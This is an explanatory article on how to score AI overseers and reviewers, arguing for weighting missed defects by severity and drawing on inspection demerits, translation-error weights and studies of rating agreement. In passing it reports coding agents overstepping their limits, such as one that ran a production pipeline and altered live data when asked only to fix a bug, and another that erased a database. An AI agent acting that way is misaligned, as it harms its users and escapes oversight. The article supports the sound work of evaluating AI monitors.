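# Weighting Missed Defects by Severity When Scoring AI Overseers

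## How overseers are scored and what an average leaves out

In AI safety research, an overseer reviews the work of an AI system and reports the defects in it. The overseer may be a person, a second AI model, or a team of both. Researchers score overseers to learn which ones to trust, usually by counting how many of the defects known to the researchers each overseer reported. This count treats a misspelled comment the same as a command that erases a customer database, so an overseer can score well and still miss the one flaw that would cause a disaster. Researchers can correct for this by counting some misses more heavily than others, by penalizing a miss more than a false alarm, or by basing the score on the worst miss. The main drawbacks of these corrections are that they require more test data and lead to more false alarms.

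### Why AI work needs an overseer

Much of the need for AI overseers comes from the volume of work to be checked. By May 2026 the AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that its developer, Anthropic, merges into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but somebody or something still has to check them. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites similar figures from OpenAI and Google, and argues that volume threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

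Researchers originally worried about the difficulty of supervising AI, a problem they call scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Volume and difficulty both push developers to hand part of the reviewing to AI. At OpenAI, an AI reviewer already reads every pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code), according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). Anyone who relies on such a reviewer needs to know how good it is.

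Reviewing is only part of oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, such as by checking AI outputs for errors. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who use software agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out programming work with some independence. Besides reviewing code, the developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and watched it run. The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which lets through any defect the tests do not cover.

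### How an experiment checks a review

Experimenters can score a review only if they already know the work's defects. They can insert flaws on purpose (planted defects), collect mistakes that AI models made unprompted and that experts or tests confirmed, or use past failures. Anthropic used past failures when it tested its automated reviewer on the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents, and found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before the code went live.

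Each flaw known to the experimenters is a reference defect. The overseer reviews the work without seeing the list of reference defects, and a person or a model then compares the overseer's findings with the list. A miss is a reference defect that the overseer did not report. A false alarm is a reported defect that is not real. Recall is the share of reference defects that the overseer did report:

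recall = reference defects reported ÷ all reference defects

The comparison is less mechanical than the formula suggests, because an overseer can reject flawed work for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gave AI models long solutions to problems in fields such as medicine, mathematics and coding. It tested whether a model could tell a flawed solution from a correct one and, separately, whether it could name the error that experts had marked. On a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o did about as well as the strongest models at the yes-or-no verdict but fell well behind them at naming the error.

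Newer work shows the same gap, though mostly in weaker models. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 AI models to review modules of chip-design code. Pooled over all the models, 94% of the correct "buggy" verdicts came with an explanation that cited the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy modules buggy and explained only 41% of them correctly. The 41% is the better measure for an overseer whose findings somebody must act on, and recall as defined here counts only defects the overseer identifies.

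Reports that match nothing on the list are also hard to score, because some are false alarms and others are real defects that the experimenters did not know about. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on issues that people had already found, so the test could not show whether the reviewer's new findings were right. One response is to build the list from every reviewer's findings. Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, pooled every flaw that any human or AI reviewer had raised about each of 600 machine-learning papers. They then had an AI model check each flaw against the manuscript and used the valid ones as the reference defects. A flaw that every reviewer overlooked is still missing from this list, so no reviewer is penalized for missing it.

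Recall also needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate, because an overseer that rejects everything misses no defects. Mahmud tested 12 models on 114 pairs of modules, one correct and one buggy in each pair, and showed them one module at a time. GPT-4.1 accepted only 1.8% of the buggy modules but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted no buggy modules and rejected 13.2% of the correct ones. In total, the models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed 59 bugs.

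The opposite failure, missing defects, is harder for a user to notice. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers, 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. A developer who saw only the comments would have had little reason to suspect that it had missed the others.

### Defects of unequal importance

Much oversight research has not needed to ask how bad a miss is, because its tasks have answers that are simply right or wrong. Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable AI assistant. They chose multiple choice partly because they could score it with an existing answer key, without experts on hand. On such a test, every wrong answer counts the same. Their full research plan would end with a verdict on how often an oversight method fails and "how harmful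 its failures are likely to be", but an answer key can only be used to measure how often it fails.

Scoring each of an overseer's judgments as simply right or wrong is still common. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a weaker AI judge labels a stronger model's answers more accurately after hearing a critic. It used programming problems and logic puzzles because correctness is easiest to measure there, which is sensible for its question. Even on these tasks, the judge's two kinds of error have different consequences. If its labels serve as rewards in training, endorsing a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

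Defects in free-form work such as code, proofs and reports vary in severity, which is how much harm a defect would do if it went uncorrected in a stated use. A single program may contain an unclear variable name, a function that fails on an empty list, and a command that deletes the data it was supposed to back up. A proof may contain a typo, or a false step that leaves the theorem unproved. Dhanorkar and colleagues point to irreversible errors by software agents, ranging from deleting a few local files to erasing a database, as an agent from the company Replit did. The least severe defects may not be worth finding. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook, where pointing it out may do more harm than good.

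When defects differ this much in severity, overall recall can reverse a ranking, and results from Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues come close to showing this. They sorted their pooled flaws into critical ones, such as methodological errors and flawed proofs, and minor ones, such as typos and formatting, and reported recall for each class. The AI system Reviewer2 found more of both than the human reviewers did (64.4% against 31.1% of critical flaws and 47.0% against 25.3% of minor ones), so it would rank above them however the two classes were weighted. TreeReview, another AI system, found more of the minor flaws than the humans did (31.6% against 25.3%) but fewer of the critical ones (24.5% against 31.1%). At those average rates, overall recall would rank TreeReview above the humans in any collection where fewer than about 49% of the flaws are critical. The reversal would be modest, since the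 differences are only six or seven percentage points, but it fits how TreeReview divides its effort, about 26% of which goes to formatting and clarity.

### Two overseers and 100 defects

Suppose an experiment uses 100 outputs of an AI system, each with exactly one reference defect. Eighty of the defects are minor, 18 are major and 2 are critical. Overseers A and B each review all 100.

| | In the test | Overseer A finds | Overseer B finds |
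|---|---|---|---|
| Minor defects | 80 | 76 (95%) | 56 (70%) |
| Major defects | 18 | 16 (89%) | 16 (89%) |
| Critical defects | 2 | 0 (0%) | 2 (100%) |
| All defects (recall) | 100 | 92 (92%) | 74 (74%) |
| False alarms | – | 10 | 40 |

Recall is 92% for A and 74% for B. A also raises fewer false alarms, with 10 among its 102 reports compared with 40 among B's 114. A scores much better on these usual measures, but it misses both critical defects, so anyone who relies on it will release them.

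There is no mistake in the arithmetic. Overall recall is the average of the recall in each class, with each class counted according to its share of the test:

A: 0.80 × 95% + 0.18 × 89% + 0.02 × 0% = 92%

B: 0.80 × 70% + 0.18 × 89% + 0.02 × 100% = 74%

Critical defects make up 2% of the test, so missing them lowers an overseer's recall by at most 2 percentage points. A's better record on minor defects raises its recall by 20 points. Recall estimates how likely an overseer is to find a defect drawn at random from a collection like this one, and A is more likely to find it. Anyone who still prefers B is relying on a judgment that recall leaves out. There are three such judgments, and they are easy to confuse.

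Suppose overseer A finds 20 minor defects that overseer B misses, and B finds 2 critical defects that A misses. Plain recall counts all of these defects equally. This implies a judgment that missing a critical defect is no worse than missing a minor one, which few people who had to live with the consequences would accept. Any other weighting requires someone to choose and defend a number for how much worse a critical miss is.

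**How much worse is a miss than a false alarm?** B's two critical catches come with 30 more false alarms than A raises, and each false alarm takes up somebody's time. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that people bypass a noisy reviewer, so they accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms. Once everyone has switched a reviewer off, it can't catch critical defects either. The trade-off is hard to judge even for a single review. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) illustrate this by asking whether a critique that describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim is better than one that raises two minor quibbles and makes no errors.

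**If a score adds up results, many good catches can make up for a bad miss, even when everyone agrees how bad each miss is.** Such a score is called compensatory. Suppose a critical miss counts as 100 times as bad as a minor one. B then beats A comfortably on the 100 outputs. But if we add more outputs with minor defects, and A still finds 95% of them and B 70%, A moves back ahead once the test contains more than 800 minor defects, although it has still missed both critical defects. A larger multiplier only increases the number of minor defects needed for this to happen. The alternative is a gate, a rule that fails the overseer outright if it breaks a stated condition, whatever the rest of its score. If the condition is that the overseer must miss no critical defects, A fails however many minor defects the test contains.

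## What severity means and how reliably it can be rated

Overseer B is better than overseer A only if someone has judged that two of the 100 defects are critical. Any score that counts some misses more heavily than others depends on such judgments. Written definitions and examples make them more consistent, but experts still often disagree about how to classify a defect's severity, and a disagreement over two defects can change which overseer scores higher.

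### Harm in a stated use

Severity is how much harm a defect would do if it went uncorrected in a stated use. It is easy to confuse with how likely the harm is, how hard the defect is to spot, and how confident the rater is.

Likelihood also matters when deciding what to fix first, but it is separate from severity. Security analysts rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, which maintains CVSS, warns against using it to measure risk. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz et al., 2023) repeats the warning and cites complaints that companies ignore it. Still, raters can't ignore likelihood completely, because almost any defect could cause a disaster through a strange enough chain of events. They usually compromise by considering only plausible harm and rating its size. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented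 reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), a study of AI models answering radiology questions, radiologists rated an error high-severity if it could plausibly lead to substantial harm, for example by causing a major delay in diagnosis. They did not see the models' answers, so how often the models made an error could not affect its rating.

How hard a defect is to spot is also separate from how severe it is. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI models that check clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They deleted facts from corrected versions of clinicians' notes and recorded separately how much each fact mattered and how much of it survived elsewhere in the note. In 45 cases they made two versions with the same fact deleted, leaving more of it behind in one than in the other. This changes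 how easily a checker notices the gap, but not how much the fact matters to the patient's care. Giving extra weight to well-hidden defects would measure the overseer's skill but would show little about the harm it prevents.

An overseer that is only half sure it has found a command that deletes customer data should report a critical defect and say that it is half sure. Calling the defect "major" as a compromise hides both how severe the defect would be and how confident the overseer is. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) made a similar separation in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, when they asked 45 scientists to assess criticisms of research papers. The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct, and rated its significance only if it was.

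### Hard cases for the definition

A backup script that overwrites the data it should copy is harmless in a prototype full of invented records but disastrous in a company's live system. Under the definition, the defect's severity depends on how the script is used, so experimenters have to state the use before anyone rates the defects. CVSS analysts can adjust a flaw's basic score for their own systems, but only 55% of the 196 users whom Wunder and colleagues surveyed use any of the optional scores at work. Prototypes sometimes become products, so if nobody can promise that the code will stay in the prototype, it seems safer to rate the defect for production.

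Raters can get this wrong even when the use is clear. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), a test of AI models as severity raters, describes a software agent whose task was only to fix a bug and write tests. The agent instead ran a full production pipeline and made changes to live data that were hard to reverse. The reference rating was 8 out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but rated it 2, partly because the system was internal.

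Sonnet's other reasons were that the bug fix was correct and the pipeline had finished without errors. A good outcome can also make a reasoning error look minor, as when two sign errors cancel and the final answer is right. The severity of such an error depends on what people will do with the reasoning. It does no harm to somebody who needs only the final number. But if an engineer will reuse the calculation with other inputs, the next answer may be wrong, and if the work is a proof or the verdict will serve as a reward in training, the reasoning itself has to be right.

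The definition is harder to apply to two defects that are minor separately but critical together. Fox and colleagues found that about a third of the facts they mapped in clinical notes appeared in more than one place. Deleting one of two mentions of a drug allergy does little damage, since the reader can still find the other, but deleting both could kill the patient. Security analysts call this problem vulnerability chaining, in which an attacker combines several flaws, and FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) has a section on it.

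Ordinary severity classes don't capture such combinations. Under the US military's inspection rules, an item with any number of minor defects and nothing worse is still a "minor defective". Fox and colleagues treated the removal of a fact from everywhere in a note as a single error. Experimenters can likewise list a combination as a separate reference defect and rate it critical. They then need to decide what counts as finding it. If correcting either flaw removes the danger, reporting one of them is enough.

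### Classes and anchored examples

Most severity scales consist of a few named classes. The inspection rules in the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) use three. A defect is critical if "judgement and experience" indicate that it would create "hazardous or unsafe conditions for individuals using, maintaining, or depending upon the product". It is also critical if it is likely to stop a major item such as a ship or aircraft from performing its tactical function. A major defect is likely to cause a failure or make the product materially less usable for its intended purpose, and a minor defect is not likely to do either. The "intended purpose" here is the stated use. Inspectors could then apply separate acceptance rules to each class.

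These definitions leave a lot to the inspector's experience. Fox and colleagues leave less to the rater in their rubric for errors in clinical notes, which has the classes critical, supporting and peripheral. Each class comes with anchors, which are worked examples of what belongs in it. Omitting a drug allergy is critical, omitting how long a symptom has lasted is supporting if the treatment plan does not depend on it, and omitting small talk is peripheral. For anything else, the rater applies these tests in order:

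1. If a competent clinician reading the note would plausibly do something different because of the error, it is critical.
2. If the error removes a safety net or creates a latent risk, it is critical even if nobody would act differently today.
3. If the error materially weakens the note as a record, it is supporting.
4. Otherwise it is peripheral.

A rater who still can't decide between two classes chooses the lower one. The second test is worth borrowing for AI work in general because it covers reasoning errors that happened to do no damage.

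AI raters agreed much more when they used the rubric. Fox and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Without the rubric, two generations of one model family gave the same grade to 66% of 171 items, for a kappa of only 0.18. Of the 52 items that one model graded "supporting", the other graded 37 "critical". With the rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 items, but the raters and items had changed as well as the instructions. On the original, harder comparison, kappa with the rubric was 0.50 to 0.56, so most of the improvement seems to come from the rubric.

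Raters who agree may still all be too harsh or too lenient. One model family called 64% of 472 items critical with the rubric, compared with 51% without it. In *One note in three* (2026), a companion study, a physician who had written the rubric graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades. The physician matched the models on 14 and was never more than one class away, but rated four of the seven facts that the models had called critical as supporting. In other checks, a clinician from outside the study matched the rubric's grades on 9 of 12 findings and went one class lower on the rest, while a physician author went one class higher on 4 of 20. These samples are too small to show whether the rubric is biased, but they show that one-class disagreements are common even with a good rubric.

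### How far people agree

Most raters have less guidance than this, and they agree less. When two scientists in Kim and colleagues' study assessed the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct but only 60% of the time on how significant it was. Part of this gap is an artifact, because significance had three levels and correctness only two, and most of the criticisms were correct. The gap disappears under Cohen's kappa (0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance), but it remains under a statistic that Kim and colleagues consider better suited to such lopsided data (0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance).

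People also rate the same flaw differently at different times. Nine months after their main survey, Wunder and colleagues asked 59 of the CVSS users to rate two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity class of at least one. Of the 118 new ratings, 51 were in a different class, 27 higher and 24 lower. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how well users rated in the main survey. Users who consulted the official documentation while rating did better, but about 30% had never read it.

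The worst results come from mental health, a high-stakes field. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses in mental-health safety tests. Only about 19% of the variation in their ratings of potential harm reflected real differences between the responses, and across the study the experts disagreed most on the highest-stakes items. Their disagreement was systematic, because they held different views about what an AI system should do for a person in distress. Averaging over more raters reduces random error but can't settle a disagreement of principle, so somebody has to decide whose standard the experiment will use.

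Raters can agree well on the boundary that matters most for overseers, the one between critical defects and everything else. *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation* (Al Sharou and Specia, 2022) followed up a much larger project whose annotators had agreed poorly on which translation errors were critical. Three translators in each of three languages were given the same 100 sentences and a list of types of critical error, and were asked whether each sentence contained one. The average kappa was between 0.71 and 0.83, depending on the language. In Italian and Arabic, the translator who had attended training and the one who had asked for clarification agreed better with each other (0.91 and 0.84) than either did with the third translator, who had only the written guidelines (0.64 to 0.70). The study was small and its sentences were hand-picked, but it suggests that asking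 a yes-or-no question and spending an hour explaining the task can greatly improve agreement.

### How well AI models rate severity

An experiment with thousands of defects will probably need AI models to do some of the rating. In July 2026 Apollo Research tested 16 models on 2,904 records of coding sessions. Another AI model had inserted a failure into each session, such as an exposed password or an unauthorized deletion. The 16 models rated each session from 1 to 10 using a written rubric. They were told which kind of failure to look for, but not where it was or how bad it was meant to be.

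The strongest models did well. Claude Opus 4.8 put the sessions in nearly the same order as the reference ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be an identical order). GPT-5.5's ratings were off by 0.9 points on average. But the reference ratings came from a series of AI models that knew about the inserted failure. Apollo's staff agreed with 99 of the 100 ratings they checked by hand, which is reassuring, though a model can still score well by sharing the reference models' biases. Only 45 of the sessions had a reference rating of 10, so the test provides little evidence about catastrophic failures.

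Some individual ratings were also far off, even where the average error was small. Apollo gives seven models' ratings of the production-pipeline incident, and none was above 7, so a rule that sent everything rated 8 or more to a human would have missed it with any of these models. In the other direction, GPT-5.4 Nano gave an 8, against a reference rating of 2, to an agent that had saved a website token that was public by design. Asking the same model again did little to correct its bias. Averaging the ratings of models from different companies helped more, because their biases partly cancel, but the best trio was still off by 0.82 points.

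A model can track human ratings closely overall and still misjudge a whole category of defect. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, asked 25 university students and four AI models to rate image descriptions from 0 to 100. Each description had one planted error in a person's age, gender, clothing type or clothing color. The students rated gender errors as the worst, followed by color, age and clothing type. Only one model, Doubao, reproduced this order, and it barely distinguished some error types. The other three were too lenient about color. The students scored descriptions with color errors 16 points lower than those with age errors, while GPT-4o scored them about 2 points higher. DeepSeek-V3 made the same mistake even though its ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the students' when both worked from text alone.

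These models are now old. The students also rated quality with no stated use in mind, so the study doesn't measure severity in the sense of harm. In an earlier study with a similar design, people ranked the defects in a different order, with color errors the worst. Researchers running overseer experiments should check a model's ratings separately for each kind of defect, because an overall correlation can hide this sort of error.

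### Finding a defect and rating it

In a study of translation, both experts and AI models often found serious errors but rated them as minor. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists mark the errors in each of 600 English–Russian translations and rate them from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counting as major. Two of the linguists supplied the reference ratings, and the researchers compared the third linguist and a range of AI models against those ratings.

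| | Major errors found | Found and rated 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 65.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.2% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.8% | 56.8% |

The expert and the models gave a rating of 2 or lower to between a sixth and a fifth of the major errors they found. This cutoff is lenient, because a 3 also counts as a minor error on this scale.

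Popov and colleagues describe this as underrating, but some of it would appear even if no rater were too lenient. They selected errors that one expert had rated highly, and a second rater will tend to rate such errors lower, just as they would tend to rate the mildest errors higher. The totals fit this explanation for some raters. GPT-5.4 marked 1.55 major errors per translation, compared with about 1.1 for each reference expert, so it wasn't reluctant to call errors major, but it often disagreed about which ones were. Claude Opus 4.6 marked only 0.77, which looks like leniency.

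Finding a defect and rating its severity are separate skills. An overseer finds a defect by noticing that something is wrong, but to rate it, the overseer has to know what the work is for and what would happen if nobody fixed the defect. Much of that information may not be in the work. GPT-5.4 found more of the major errors than the human expert did, but it also underrated slightly more of them. Among Apollo's raters, Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly failed to notice violations, whereas larger Claude models often noticed them and then discounted them.

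Scoring should use the severity that the experimenters' list gives each reference defect, and the overseer should get credit for reporting a defect even if it rates the severity differently. The exception is when the overseer's ratings determine what happens to its reports. If people read only the reports marked critical, they won't see a critical defect that the overseer marked minor, so the experiment should count it as a miss.

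### What a one-class error does to a score

Suppose a miss counts 1 if the defect is minor, 5 if major and 25 if critical (the next section covers the origin of these weights). An overseer's weighted recall is the total weight of the defects it found divided by the total weight of all reference defects. The 100 defects in the running example weigh 80 × 1 + 18 × 5 + 2 × 25 = 220. Overseer A found defects weighing 156 and overseer B found defects weighing 186, so A's weighted recall is 71% and B's is 85%.

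Now suppose the rater puts one or both of the critical defects one class too low:

| Rating of the two critical defects | Total weight | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both critical | 220 | 71% | 85% |
| One critical, one major | 200 | 78% | 83% |
| Both major | 180 | 87% | 81% |

Two ratings that are each wrong by one class are enough to put A in the lead again. A's score rises by 16 points, although it has found nothing new, because the defects it missed now weigh less. Errors this large are realistic. With these weights, the seven facts that the AI raters called critical in *One note in three* would weigh 175 before the physician's corrections and 95 after them.

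Wrongly rating major defects as critical can do as much damage, because there are so many more major defects to misrate. If the rater promotes two of the 18 major defects, half of the defects in the "critical" class don't belong there. If A found those two, its measured recall on critical defects rises from 0% to 50%, even though it caught no truly critical defects.

Confusing a critical defect with a major one changes the defect's weight by 20 points, while confusing a major one with a minor one changes it by only 4. If experimenters can get second and third opinions on only some defects, they should choose those that might be critical.

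## Adding up misses with severity weights

The weights of 1, 5 and 25 that put overseer B ahead of overseer A come from the translation industry, which grades texts that may contain misplaced commas, dangerous mistakes or both. Factory inspectors graded telephone parts in much the same way in the 1920s. The weighted scores are easy to calculate, though the weights themselves are hard to defend. Choosing between two overseers often doesn't require exact weights.

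### Weighted loss and weighted recall

Give every reference defect a severity weight w, and let x be 1 if the overseer reported the defect and 0 if the overseer missed it. Weighted loss is the total weight of the misses, and weighted recall can be written in the same notation:

weighted loss = Σ w(1 − x)

weighted recall = Σ wx ÷ Σ w = 1 − (weighted loss ÷ Σ w)

The symbol Σ means a sum over all the reference defects. In the running example, A misses 4 minor, 2 major and 2 critical defects, for a loss of 4 × 1 + 2 × 5 + 2 × 25 = 64. B misses 24 minor and 2 major defects, for a loss of 34. Dividing each loss by the total weight of 220 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the same weighted recall as before, 70.9% for A and 84.5% for B.

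Weighted recall depends only on the ratios between weights, so doubling every weight doesn't change it. Three severity classes therefore require choosing two numbers: how many minor misses are as bad as one major miss, and how many are as bad as one critical miss. Even with a weight of 25 for each critical defect, an overseer that missed both critical defects but found everything else would still score 77%, because those two make up only 50 of the 220 points.

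Weighted loss reflects the total severity of the missed defects, which weighted recall does not. Missing half of a set of typos and missing half of a set of database-erasing commands both give a weighted recall of 50%, but the weighted loss is much larger for the commands. Neither measure includes false alarms, so B's 40 false alarms don't affect its scores here.

The weights describe how bad each miss is, not how often such defects turn up. Experimenters may plant many more critical defects than real work contains, simply to have enough of them to measure. The raw total then exaggerates the part that critical defects play in ordinary use. To correct for this, experimenters can take the overseer's miss rate in each class and combine it with how common the class is in real work:

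expected loss per output = Σ (frequency in use × weight × miss rate), summed over the classes

If the real mix matches the one in the running example, A's expected loss per output is 0.80 × 1 × 5% + 0.18 × 5 × 11% + 0.02 × 25 × 100% = 0.64, and B's is 0.34. Critical defects account for 0.50 of A's 0.64.

### Demerits for telephone parts

Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, set out the weighting method in *A Method of Rating Manufactured Product* (1928). Dodge argued that the percentage of perfect parts is a poor yardstick for a complex product, because a telephone transmitter with no carbon in it then counts the same as a blemish in the finish. Inspectors instead sorted defects into four classes and charged each defect a number of "demerits":

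demerits per unit = w₁d₁/n₁ + w₂d₂/n₂ + …

Here w is the number of demerits for one defect of a given type, d is the number of such defects found, and n is the number of units inspected for them. In Dodge's example, on telephone exchange equipment, the four weights were 100, 60, 25 and 5. Inspectors found 1,427 defects in 111,351 units over the reference period. The most serious class accounted for 58% of the defects and 83% of the demerits. Later quality engineers commonly used weights of 100, 50, 10 and 1, so the worst defect counts 100 times as much as the mildest, rather than 20 times.

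Dodge weighted defects because a defect that gets into service causes trouble, and trouble costs money. A demerit is therefore a rough estimate of relative cost. Engineers could rarely work out the exact cost, but they could estimate the ratios from complaints, past failures and their knowledge of how the equipment was used. Dodge also thought the number of classes should depend on how accurately people could make these estimates. Raters of AI work often disagree by one class, so three classes are probably as many as most oversight experiments can support.

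Weighting isn't always worth the trouble. *Statistical methods in quality control X. Classification of defects and quality rating* (1946) accepts a plain percentage of defective units for simple products, where inspectors check only a few characteristics, and recommends classifying defects by seriousness when they check many. By the same reasoning, a plain count of misses is adequate for an overseer that checks multiple-choice answers but not for one that reviews a large program.

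### Weights for translation errors

Many translation companies and researchers use a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which an evaluator marks each error in a text, classifies it and assigns it a severity. The default multipliers are 0 for a neutral remark, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major error and 25 for a critical one. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) defines a critical error as one that makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm. It recommends exponential spacing because the risk rises so much from one class to the next. This is a good reason for steep weights, but it supports 1, 4 and 16 or 1, 10 and 100 just as well as 1, 5 and 25.

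*Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, uses multipliers of 50 for minor errors, 150 for major errors and 1,500 for critical errors, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 30. A perfect translation gets 100 marks, and the evaluator deducts 100 times the total penalty divided by the number of characters in the sample. For an error type with a weight of 1, a sample of 1,500 characters loses about 3 marks for a minor error, 10 for a major error and all 100 for a critical error. In a sample ten times as long, the same critical error deducts only 10 marks, although it is just as harmful. The multiplier therefore works almost like an automatic fail on a short text but has much less effect on a long one. Lommel and colleagues note that many rating systems fail any translation that contains a critical error, which suggests that their users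 don't trust a multiplier alone to penalize such errors enough.

Some users object to proportional scoring for major errors as well. Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations that would fail a one-page sample for one major mistranslation, but would fail a seven-page sample for three or four rather than seven. They attribute this to readers becoming more alert to errors as they meet more of them, and propose a scoring curve that allows for it. An overseer's score should reflect the harm done, not a reader's growing irritation, so seven major defects missed in seven separate outputs should count seven times as much as one, unless they make one another worse.

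In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues chose their severity weights by experiment. For each of two language pairs, professional translators marked the errors in ten sets of translations, some by machines and some by people. Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error. For each weighting, they drew 10,000 alternative test sets by resampling the text and counted how often the ten sets of translations ranked in the same order as on the full test. They also checked whether the order matched the overall ratings of a separate group of professional translators. They settled on 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation errors, such as the wrong style of quotation mark.

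With these weights, the order stayed the same in 39% of the resampled tests for English to German and 28% for Chinese to English. One combination with a major weight of 10 reached 43% for German but only 19% for Chinese, and none of the reported combinations with a weight of 10 matched the professionals' order. The weight of 5 therefore gave the most repeatable and credible ranking of translations, but nobody derived it from how much harm a major error does. Choosing weights for repeatable rankings may even favor low weights, because a high weight on a rare class of error makes the result depend on a few errors.

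Freitag and colleagues also dropped the critical class, because its definition often depends on context and they expected the line between critical and major to be highly subjective. Dropping it is reasonable for general translation with no stated use. In an oversight experiment, however, the use is known, and raters can agree fairly well on which defects are critical if someone explains the task to them. Experimenters who use the weights 1 and 5 unchanged would lose the critical class, which matters most to them.

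Severity weighting still varies in practice. *RUBRIC-MQM* (Kim, 2025) reports that the default MQM scheme keeps all four severities, while the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs shared tests for translation researchers, uses weights of 0, 1 and 5 and limits the penalty for any one sentence to 25. WMT also uses severity weights to score programs that look for errors in translations, which is closer to scoring overseers. Its main measure for this task is a severity-weighted F1 score (WMT, 2025). F1 combines recall with precision, the share of reported errors that are real, so a program cannot do well by flagging everything. The programs had to label each error as major or minor, with no critical class. Researchers have built similar weighted scores for medicine, radiology and text recognition.

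### Juran's score for inspectors

Demerits grade the product, although the Bell System also used them to compare the workmanship of individual operators. Joseph Juran, an influential writer on quality control, gave a formula for grading the inspector. Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate* reproduces it:

accuracy of inspector = (d − k) ÷ (d − k + b)

The inspector reports d defects, k of which are good units wrongly rejected, and a second, "check" inspection finds b defects that the inspector missed. Juran's accuracy is (d − k) ÷ (d − k + b), the number of real defects the inspector found divided by the number of real defects in the product, which is the same as recall. It is (102 − 10) ÷ (102 − 10 + 8) = 92% for overseer A and (114 − 40) ÷ (114 − 40 + 26) = 74% for overseer B.

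The formula removes false alarms from the count but does not penalize them, and it treats all defects as equally serious. Replacing the numbers of defects found and missed with their total weights gives weighted recall, which for A is 156 ÷ (156 + 64). Because the formula relies on the check inspection to find misses, b excludes any defect that both inspectors overlook. A pooled list of reference defects has the same weakness.

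Juran estimated that inspecting every item catches about 87% of the defects. A Lean Journey calculates that if each inspection catches 85%, three inspections should miss only 0.15³, or about 0.3%. By the same calculation, three reviews by overseer A would miss about 0.05% of the defects. But this assumes that every defect has the same chance of being caught each time. If A missed the two critical defects because it can't recognize defects of that kind, it will miss them again. Weighted recall would not fix the calculation, because it too is an average over defects of different kinds. The calculation requires A's recall on critical defects and some evidence that its misses are random.

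### When weighting lowers a score

Severity weights can raise a score or lower it. Weighting raised B's score by about 10 points and lowered A's by about 21, and a short derivation shows why.

Write mean(w) for the average weight of a reference defect and mean(x) for the average of x, which is simply recall. The covariance of weight and detection measures whether the overseer tends to find the heavier defects or the lighter ones:

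cov(w, x) = mean(wx) − mean(w) × mean(x)

Weighted recall is mean(wx) ÷ mean(w). Rearranging the covariance to get mean(wx) and dividing by mean(w) gives:

weighted recall = recall + cov(w, x) ÷ mean(w)

In the running example, the average weight is 2.2. The results for the two overseers are:

A: cov = 1.56 − 2.2 × 0.92 = −0.464, so weighted recall = 92% − 21.1% = 70.9%

B: cov = 1.86 − 2.2 × 0.74 = +0.232, so weighted recall = 74% + 10.5% = 84.5%

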